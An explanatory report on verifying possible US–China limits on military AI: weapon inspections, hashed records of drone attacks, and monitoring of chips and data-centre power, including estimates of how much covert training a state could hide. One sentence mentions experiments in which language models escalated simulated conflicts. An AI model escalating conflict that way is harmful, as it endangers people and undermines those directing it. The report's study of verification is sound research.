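# Can limits on military AI between the US and China be verified?

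## Why compliance is hard to check when the limit is on software

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Few states hold back for long unless they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. The United States and China are both bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, which raises the question of whether each could check the other's compliance with any agreed limits on it.

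According to the literature, whether an agreement can be verified depends on what it limits. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on human involvement in the military use of AI, but neither government has announced a way of checking it.

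### What verification involves

Verification is any process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the state showing that it complies and "Verifier" for the state or body checking it. In a treaty between the US and China, each government would be both. A Verifier can work alone, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. The Prover can also help by admitting inspectors or handing over records.

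An agreement needs ways both to detect breaches and to punish them, because a state that expects no penalty has little reason to fear detection. A breach has to be detected before it can be punished, and the timing of detection also matters. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if monitors discover a forbidden AI model only after its makers have trained and copied it, they learn of the breach too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

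### Why software resists inspection

National technical means work well on things that are large and slow to build, but badly on code. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that a "smart" bomb or missile may look the same as a "dumb" one. An observer may be able to see a vehicle's sensors, but not the algorithm that interprets their data. Some uses of AI have no visible exterior at all. CNAS gives the example of limits on AI in nuclear command and control, where an adversary would probably have nothing to observe.

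Civilian uses of AI make compliance harder to check. Software that plans deliveries can also help coordinate drones, and the chips that train a commercial model can train a military one, so a treaty cannot simply forbid the technology. CNAS compares a "no AI" rule to nineteenth-century states promising "no industrialization", because nobody could have said where the forbidden part began. If a treaty permits some uses and bans others, the Verifier has to find a program and also determine what it is for.

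A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it lacks one, since the Verifier will always wonder about undeclared teams or buildings. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors usually handle this problem by checking what the Prover has declared, looking separately for omissions, and, where possible, counting an input that exists in finite amounts. The more of that input the Prover can account for, the less it could be hiding. This kind of accounting suits chips but not copies of a program.

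Sampling offers a partial way round the problem. Imagine a treaty that forbids drones to choose their own targets, and a fleet of 10,000 drones of which 5% break the rule. An inspector picks drones at random from a complete list and always recognises an offender. Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a compliant drone, so the chance that *n* inspections find at least one violator is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

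If 5% of a fleet's drones violate the limit, inspecting ten at random gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation, and inspecting 59 gives about a 95% chance. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 59 inspections would also be enough for 100,000 drones. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they examine, they need 119 inspections for the same 95% chance. These numbers are manageable, and the method would work fairly well if the software didn't change after inspection.

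But the owner can change software after an inspection. Suppose all 59 sampled drones pass on Monday, and on Tuesday the owner sends a new program to the whole fleet. The share of violators may now be 100%, and Monday's result gives no information about it. Inspecting all 10,000 drones would not have helped, because it would have established only what they were running on Monday. The owner could also load a compliant version shortly before the inspectors arrive. By contrast, an inspector who counts 300 missiles on Monday can be fairly sure there are about 300 on Friday, because building another takes a factory and time, and may leave traces that satellites can see.

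This is the software update problem, and CNAS considers inspections a weak solution until states can overcome it. One response, covered in the next section, is to monitor the software continuously. But Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the CNAS argument, that armed forces also update software for innocent reasons. An improvement installed just before a conflict could set off an alert, and the other side could mistake it for a violation.

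### The price of letting the other side look

Continuous access would resolve many of these difficulties if states would grant it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they so often refuse. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. This trade-off helps explain why rivals keep arming when they could, in principle, negotiate the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

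Their formal model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period the first state can spend *k* on a secret programme, which succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself. If the programme fails in that period, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ, so cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 0.1 and τ at 0.5, for instance, that is 0.55. A deal without inspections can hold if

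δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

*S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, *W* is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side.

So there is a floor, a level of monitoring below which cheating is worthwhile. Inspections can raise monitoring (τ) above the floor, but they also create a ceiling, a degree of openness beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Surprisingly, without the ceiling, some deal is always available in the model, however great the temptation to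 cheat.

The historical cases fit the model reasonably well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because these ships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They reached no such deal on aircraft or armies. Countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use, so checking would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. The danger was greater for Iraq in the 1990s. Reassuring the United States meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him, while the United States was trying to bring down his regime. Other scholars hold that inspections could never have proved Iraq's innocence. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the 2003 invasion, and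 conclude that the obstacle was the danger inspections posed to the regime.

The trade-off can also ease. In the early 1980s Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Three historical settings are too few to establish how often the trade-off decided the outcome, though their arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

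Inspectors would need a lot of access to check a limit on software, because code is small, quick to change and often similar to civilian software. But a state can probably give only a little access safely, because the code that would show compliance may also show an enemy how to fool the weapon. In a related comparison, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact.

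### Where military AI falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors learn by accident. Vaynman and Volpe examined twenty-four weapons technologies and found that the prospects for control are worst when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone".

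| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, from about 1970 | High | Low | US-Soviet limits that satellites could check |
| Large warships | High | High | Naval treaties without inspections |
| Nuclear material production | Low | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Low | High | A treaty without a standing verification regime |
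| Military AI | Low | High | No verified limits so far |

Limits on missiles were hard to verify at first. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities, and a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 after Moscow refused inspections of both. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in hardened silos, while the space rockets were still on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the silos, which made the two kinds of rocket look different in any satellite image.

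Limits on biotechnology have been harder to verify. Daley observes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. The technology was not the only obstacle, because ordinary politics, including quarrels over export controls, also hurt the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

AI was not among the twenty-four technologies in the original study. Vaynman and Volpe later placed it in the dead zone, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that a civilian drone network for watching crops could switch to reconnaissance or strikes with minimal adjustment, and that checking an AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data. They have no record of failed AI negotiations to support this extension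 of their theory, although the original study did place drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone.

AI's placement could change, and it may not apply to all AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could require military AI to run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, which would do for it roughly what silos did for missiles. They also suggest watermarks, but an update could remove a mark that exists only in software. The large data centres behind the most capable models are easier to monitor because outsiders can observe their power use and cooling. Daley places them somewhere between silos and biotechnology.

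### How much certainty is enough

A verifier can never be completely certain, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspectors on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The sides also disagreed over procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checking.

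Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, shows how people reach such judgements. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard this would be and what else might expose it. The scientific evidence ruled out some positions on each side but did not settle the dispute.

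Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think it causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each government refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. The 1963 dispute fits both accounts. Fear of espionage helps explain why the numbers were so low, but not why seven was adequate and three was not. The difference between the accounts matters for AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a tool that proves compliance without exposing secrets should make agreements possible, whereas on Gallagher's account opponents could still fight over whatever doubt the tool left. Daley expects the two problems to worsen each other, as fear of spying restricts access and opponents then use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

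The drone example involves the same kind of choice. The figure of 59 inspections assumes that a violation matters if it involves 5% of the fleet, and that a 95% chance of detecting it is enough. A government worried about violations in 1% of the fleet would need 299 inspections for the same chance of detection. It can't use a formula to decide which threshold is right.

How much verification states demand depends heavily on the weapon's military value. Harack and colleagues note that states took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, holding out until they had solved the verification problem. But states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand considerable certainty before any major agreement on AI,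 because a hidden breach might bring a large military advantage.

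## Inspecting weapons and the records of their use

The most direct way to check a limit on military AI is to examine the weapons that use it. CNAS discusses three approaches: inspectors could read a weapon's software, states could limit features that are visible from outside, or states could agree on how a weapon must behave.

The most intrusive option is for a third party to visit military sites and read the code in particular weapons to check that it complies with the agreement. Inspectors could learn military secrets, and a state could change the software after they leave. States could prevent later changes by building the approved code into the hardware, for instance in read-only memory, but this would also block useful updates.

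Inspectors can check limits on a weapon's physical features without seeing its software. States that fear swarms of small "smart" drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, smart or not. Inspectors would then check size, weight, endurance or payload, which are easy to observe and hard to change. The inspected state would keep its code secret, but it would also give up weapons that worried nobody. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because a rule against only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best rule for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann also thinks it is too late for such a ban, as about 40 countries already own armed drones. Kallenborn (2025),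 in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, reports that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones of all kinds.

Rules on behaviour are the least intrusive for the inspected side. States might agree, for example, on how an uncrewed warship must act near other vessels. The crews of those vessels could see whether it complied, and each navy could keep its algorithms secret. Compliance can't be checked this way for uses of AI that outsiders cannot observe, and good behaviour in one encounter is weak evidence about the next if the owner can update the ship in between. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers attacked, but the restrictions collapsed in wartime. CNAS suggests that complicated rules may survive better in peacetime, so rules for tense encounters at sea probably have better prospects than rules for battle.

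### Opening only part of a weapon

The more of a weapon inspectors need to see, the more secrets an inspection exposes. Mittelsteadt (2021) disputes that they need to see all of it, which many experts have assumed because any unexamined part could hide an AI program. The study, *AI Verification*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deals with two narrower questions: whether a weapon contains AI, and which functions that AI could command.

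A drone has subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications, firing and so on. Mittelsteadt proposes that states open only the relevant ones to inspectors, as "verification zones", and keep the rest closed, as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI. If the rule is that a human must order each shot, they would examine the firing subsystem and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes only if commands to fire can come only from a human, through parts that the inspectors can see. The builder could prevent closed zones from sending such commands by leaving out any physical connection to the open zones, or by adding a software "checkpoint" that filters what passes between them. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire.

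Few existing weapons would suit this method because their subsystems are often too entangled to separate. States would probably have to introduce the zones gradually, as they design new weapons. Mittelsteadt adds that checkpoints may slow a weapon down and that greater openness raises the risk of cyberattack. The method also checks only who can fire. If an AI supplies the coordinates and a person approves them, the drone passes inspection even if the person gives the target little thought.

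Inspectors could instead look for specialised AI chips, which would reveal less than reading code. Mittelsteadt considers this a crude first test, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest amount a small drone may need. Kallenborn trusts the test more and thinks not finding an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, though finding one would prove little. Mittelsteadt's caution seems safer for small drones. More efficient AI and better ordinary processors would weaken the test further.

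### Noticing changes after an inspection

All of these inspections show only a weapon's condition on the day of the visit. To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt suggests using a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a record. The code doesn't reveal the record now, but it can be used later to check whether anyone has altered it. It is usually computed with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. One common hash function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text.

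An inspector could hash a drone's approved software, keep the resulting 64-character string, and repeat the calculation at the next visit. Matching strings would mean the software was the same at both visits. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that hashes the software from time to time and broadcasts the result.

Mittelsteadt considers it very unlikely that anyone will break the best hash functions. The equipment that reads the program is a weaker point. A matching hash shows that the program presented for hashing is the approved one, but the Verifier needs another reason to believe that the drone runs it. Innocent updates would also change the hash, so each would require a new inspection.

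A second possibility is to scramble the code so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Inspectors could then keep a copy. Scrambling was not secure when Mittelsteadt wrote. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that the best scrambling took about a day's work to undo.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual suggestion is to monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor would compare a drone's emissions with their normal pattern and report deviations, without reading any code. In research that DARPA funded, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But that research dealt with detecting intruders' software, and a state hiding changes to its own software would be a more capable opponent. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also alter the signal. Harack and colleagues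 call the idea very speculative for weapons and note that it works only while the device is running.

### What a state might prove about its weapons

Harack and colleagues start from the Prover's side and examine four claims that a state might try to prove about an AI-enabled weapon.

A state might show that a weapon's AI cannot access certain functions, such as firing. This is technically possible now. The state would reveal the hardware design to a neutral party, who would probably also need to examine the devices themselves, and would have to repeat the check in some way for every device of that class. The proof covers only the computer on board, so an automated system elsewhere could still send the order to fire. The weapon would still be restricted, because it would have to stay in contact with that system, and an enemy may be able to disrupt the link.

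The state might instead show that the device has too little computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. That too is technically possible now, although the threshold would need regular revision as AI software becomes more efficient. Both proofs would expose details of the weapon's design. Ways of checking a design without revealing it are possible in theory but still speculative.

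All the proposed ways to prove that a weapon contains an approved AI model are speculative. The state would first have to show that the model obeys the rules, and then that the weapon contains that model and no other. Harack and colleagues consider chips that run only licensed models, and models encrypted so that they work on a single device. The second idea would rule out updates, which they see as a major drawback. The least speculative version is to load the model in a facility that both sides have checked, where the device would encrypt it and compute a fingerprint of it, called a cryptographic commitment. Inspectors could later compare fingerprints without seeing the model, perhaps even on a weapon's wreckage. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware or facilities, and doing so would take several years of focused work, by an optimistic estimate.

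Finally, a state might try to prove that it followed the rules when it used the weapon. Chips that enforce rules during combat are highly speculative. They would add to the computing load, and armed forces may not accept a weapon that can shut itself down. Keeping records and checking them afterwards needs no speculative technology, and researchers have worked out this option in some detail.

### Checking an attack after the fact

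The idea of inspecting records of a weapon's use comes from *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper by Gubrud and Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Instead, they proposed a treaty under which a human selects each target and starts each attack, with records that an international body could examine later.

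In a hypothetical case, a state that has joined the treaty flies a remotely controlled drone near a front line. Its operator sees a radar vehicle on the screen, selects it, and orders the drone to fire at 14:02:07. A recorder at the console saves the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records that it launched a missile at 14:02:09, and the state keeps both files.

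A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to all parties, sits next to the console recorder. It computes a hash of the console file and stores the hash with the time of the order. It also sends this entry over the radio link to a second glass box on the drone, which stores it with the launch time and a hash of the drone's data. At their next visit, inspectors from the treaty body collect the entries and check that the boxes are working. The inspectors then hold a commitment to each file but know nothing about the attack beyond its timing.

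Eight months later another government alleges that the drone chose its own target, and the treaty body asks for the files. It hashes what the state hands over and compares the results with the strings it already holds. If they match, the state has not altered the files since the glass boxes sealed them. The video shows a person selecting the vehicle and giving the order. The order came two seconds before the launch, so it could have caused it, and the console's entry in the drone's glass box shows that the console and the drone were in contact at the time.

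That is good evidence of human control only if the files were true when the state made them, because a false record would also match its own hash. Separate records at the console and on the drone, personal keys for the operator and commander, and inspections of the glass boxes would make a false record harder to produce. Even so, Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Harack and colleagues note that if the data is stored in military facilities, outsiders would have to trust that it came from the weapon's real operations. In 2024 Altmann still listed cheating and defences against it among the subjects that researchers need to study systematically.

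Inspectors also cannot determine from the files what counts as human control. Suppose the video shows that the software highlighted one vehicle and the operator approved it within a second. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept that as human control, because they want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition of it. They complain that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required a human to "select" targets but left unclear whether the operator had to pick out a target or could just say "Go". Negotiators would have to settle such questions before anyone could judge a recording.

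The files also would not show that the drone has no autonomous mode or that the state recorded every attack, so the treaty body would need other evidence. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a human could, or for large swarms that adapt to events in ways no team of operators could manage. Investigators could also examine downed drones, and one that seemed unable to receive remote commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large group of drones may be following routes that people programmed in advance. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, also expect records to be used alongside routine inspections and national intelligence.

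The treaty body could inspect the files on a random sample of attacks without waiting for an accusation, and leave the other files closed. It would choose the sample after the state had lodged its commitments, when it was too late to alter the files. As with the drone fleet, a sample of 59 would probably reveal at least one violation if 5% of attacks broke the rules, provided that the files were honest and the violations recognisable.

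### The objections of secrecy and delay

The equipment would probably not be the main obstacle. Altmann points out that armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and would need to add only the hash software, the glass boxes and a way to read them. Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. Harack and colleagues are less sure about storage, because some weapons may operate alone for months and could not hold all their data on board.

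Secrecy is a harder problem, because even 59 files would show outsiders how a military finds its targets, what its sensors can see and how its crews work. Harack and colleagues would prefer a computer to check the files without anyone seeing them. But the program would have to determine whether an attack complied with the rules, which might include the laws of war, and turning legal requirements into code is extremely difficult. Without such a program, human evaluators would have to see the files, and they would inevitably learn more than they needed to.

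Waiting to share the files makes them less sensitive. Altmann proposes a delay of some months, but not much more than a year, so that the information no longer matters to the fighting. But a long delay makes the check less useful to the other side. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verification should expose a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Records that arrive a year later cannot meet that standard in a short war, though they might still deter some unlawful attacks, because commanders would know that somebody may eventually watch the video.

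The delay matters most if a state is secretly preparing a whole force to fight autonomously. Gubrud and Altmann doubt that a state could do this unnoticed, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. This is plausible for sophisticated systems but less so for simple ones. Kallenborn observes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets, but that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures.

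With five years of serious work, engineers might build hardware that reports which model a weapon contains, and they could test the glass boxes at little cost. It is much less certain that they could find a way to check a weapon's design or combat records without exposing them, and states may refuse access until they do. Harack and colleagues therefore expect the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons to rise only from "very limited" to "limited" in that time.

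## Monitoring the chips and data centres behind large models

The software in a weapon is easy to hide and change, but the most capable AI models depend on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Many analysts therefore propose verifying limits on AI by monitoring compute, meaning these chips and the calculations run on them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, focuses on compute rather than the other things AI needs because AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and nobody can train a large model without them. Electricity has so many uses that high consumption proves little, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a state could easily conceal them. Daley adds that AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which should make new ones easier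 to track.

The RAND paper draws on existing research and on 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. It covers only large-scale compute use, defined as the amount thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Checking smaller amounts would take more precise methods and could intrude on consumer computers.

### Four claims to check

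Suppose a state declares three large AI data centres and lists what it has run in each. In the RAND framework, the Verifier has to establish four things:

1. The declared models and outputs really came from the declared code and data.
2. They pass the tests that the agreement sets.
3. The three data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no other large data centre, and no equivalent collection of chips spread over many sites.

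If all four claims are true, the state cannot have used large-scale compute to break the rules, unless it combined small violations under several headings into a large one. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim the Verifier checks least well. If the Verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would be only about 30% effective.

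The Verifier could test a declaration by re-running random segments of the training on separate chips and checking whether the results roughly match. A Prover might still be able to invent plausible results for work it never did, so the Verifier would need further tests to detect this.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims without the others.

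| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records of what each chip ran | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of computing | Needs research and trusted chips for the analysis |
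| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Usable now |

On-chip features would give the fullest picture, because the chip would record its own work. But the Verifier would have to trust a chip that the Prover operates and that an untrusted company may have designed or made. Such features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

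Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing data centres. But the devices are less precise because they have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside. A precise system might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. But a violator could limit a secret project to a few vetted people, and automation may reduce how many it needs. Military programmes already vet their staff, so whistleblowers are probably less likely there than in a commercial laboratory.

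Inspectors could also visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can learn much less about what those chips have been computing.

Satellites may miss an undeclared data centre if it is underground or resembles another kind of facility. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, although chips already sold would be hard to trace. Enforcing export controls offers a chance to practise tracking chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which are fairly well established, and a newer method that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers.

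### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computing to become verifiable after five years of serious work, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume, for example, that developers can split training among small data centres at little cost, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. Under their scheme, states would install simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and build a "mutually verified data center" to check the resulting evidence without exposing secrets.

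Baker and colleagues explain how a small facility of this kind might work. The Verifier supplies and secures the chips, so it can trust the results. The Prover controls the surrounding room, where it can block radio signals, supervise the operators and search people as they leave. The facility can then take in a large amount of secret data and release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

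*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly detailed design for monitoring the hardware in ordinary data centres. It proposes placing a device on every cable that connects a data centre's chips to the outside world. The device computes a cryptographic commitment to everything that passes through and sends only the commitments to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier chooses some commitments at random, and the Prover sends the matching data to the trusted facility, which re-runs the declared work and compares the outputs. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 of them would give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

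The design also protects the Prover. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the Prover read every message to the Verifier and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. But this is a specification, and nobody has reported building the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Exact re-runs are difficult because AI systems do not always produce identical outputs from identical inputs. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving by cable, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out. This is a serious gap if the result is a small military model that fits on a portable drive.

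### What sensors could detect in 2026

Researchers have made more progress on sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Software learned the pattern of current the chip drew during its declared work, which was running a trained model and sitting idle. Kimpson then hid short bursts of training in this work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

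The monitor needs a recording that contains only permitted work, but it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of recordings to set the threshold for an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A Verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording, which requires more access to the Prover's chips. The test used one chip and one small model, so it does not show how the method would perform in a large data centre with many kinds of work.

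A power meter for a whole building is less intrusive. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a data centre and detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no effort to hide them. The best evasion they tried hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But they caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day, and the evasion at least roughly doubled the compute needed for training. These results come from simulated data, and the simulation treats smaller training runs as background noise, so the method could reveal a large secret project but is not designed to find a small one.

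Measuring how much computing took place is harder. A power meter records energy, and the energy a calculation uses depends on the numbers involved and the format the chip stores them in. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested NVIDIA A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and found that an operation in one common format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An operator could run the declared work at the low end of this range, let the Verifier assume the high end, and use the difference for secret work.

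In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The operator uses the other 58% of the time for secret work in a simpler number format, which runs twice as fast. The secret work then amounts to

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

or 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. This is an upper limit on what the power readings fail to rule out, and a real operator might not reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. If the Verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the upper limit would fall to 5.9%.

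### Why small military models escape

Baker and colleagues say that monitoring compute might help verify military limits, among other rules. An agreement might, for example, restrict the use of weapons data to train the largest models. But they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate for 90 days. It performs

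10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

and a data centre with 10,000 such chips performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵. Now assume that a model for recognising targets takes 10²¹ operations to train. One chip could do that in 29 days. If the Verifier could account for all but 1% of the data centre's work, which would be an impressive result, the missing 1% would still be enough to train some 310 of these models.

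The 10²¹ figure is an assumption, and real targeting models may need more or less. The 1% error is optimistic. At 5.9% of full capacity, the best limit from the A100 tests, the unexplained computing on these 10,000 chips would be enough for about 4,600 such models. A state could also avoid monitored sites altogether. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that an agreement would bring large clusters of chips under monitoring but says that small secret ones might escape it. Under the 10²¹ assumption, a single chip could supply enough computing for one targeting model in about a month.

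Monitoring might still work for larger military systems. Defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and armed forces may come to rely on very large models for planning and command. But monitoring would reveal more about how a company trained the original model than about how an army later adapted it. Baker and colleagues think their methods could check compliance with a rule that covers 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a violation could then be very small. Adding some weapons data at the end of training might be such a violation.

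Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more hopeful about compute limits. They hypothesise that risk rises with compute more consistently in military AI than in AI generally. If so, a limit on military compute might reduce the danger without holding back civilian AI. They offer no data for the hypothesis and propose studies of how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. They cite experiments in which language models escalated simulated conflicts, but not as evidence that models with more compute are more dangerous. The hypothesis seems more plausible for strategic planning, which may benefit from a very large general model, than for recognising a tank. A limit on only military compute would require the Verifier to distinguish military from civilian work, often in the same data centre.

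### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Monitoring would have to do less under Daley's proposal, which would warn each side of the other's largest projects without limiting them. In this "reference case", the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on covered chips, and let the other side monitor it. AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large data centres would keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if they did not match.

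The proposal assumes that both governments want warning more than secrecy. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to join. The governments would also have to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. Some models can also gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

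Even if both governments wanted the agreement, better monitoring might not bring it closer. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in monitoring data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are, or how quickly the country could mobilise them for a war. The monitored state also has to consider what future software might reveal from data that its rival has stored. It may respond by handing over less, which could lead its rival to doubt its compliance and demand more access, renewing the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes cheating easier to catch but also reduces how much openness a state can safely allow.

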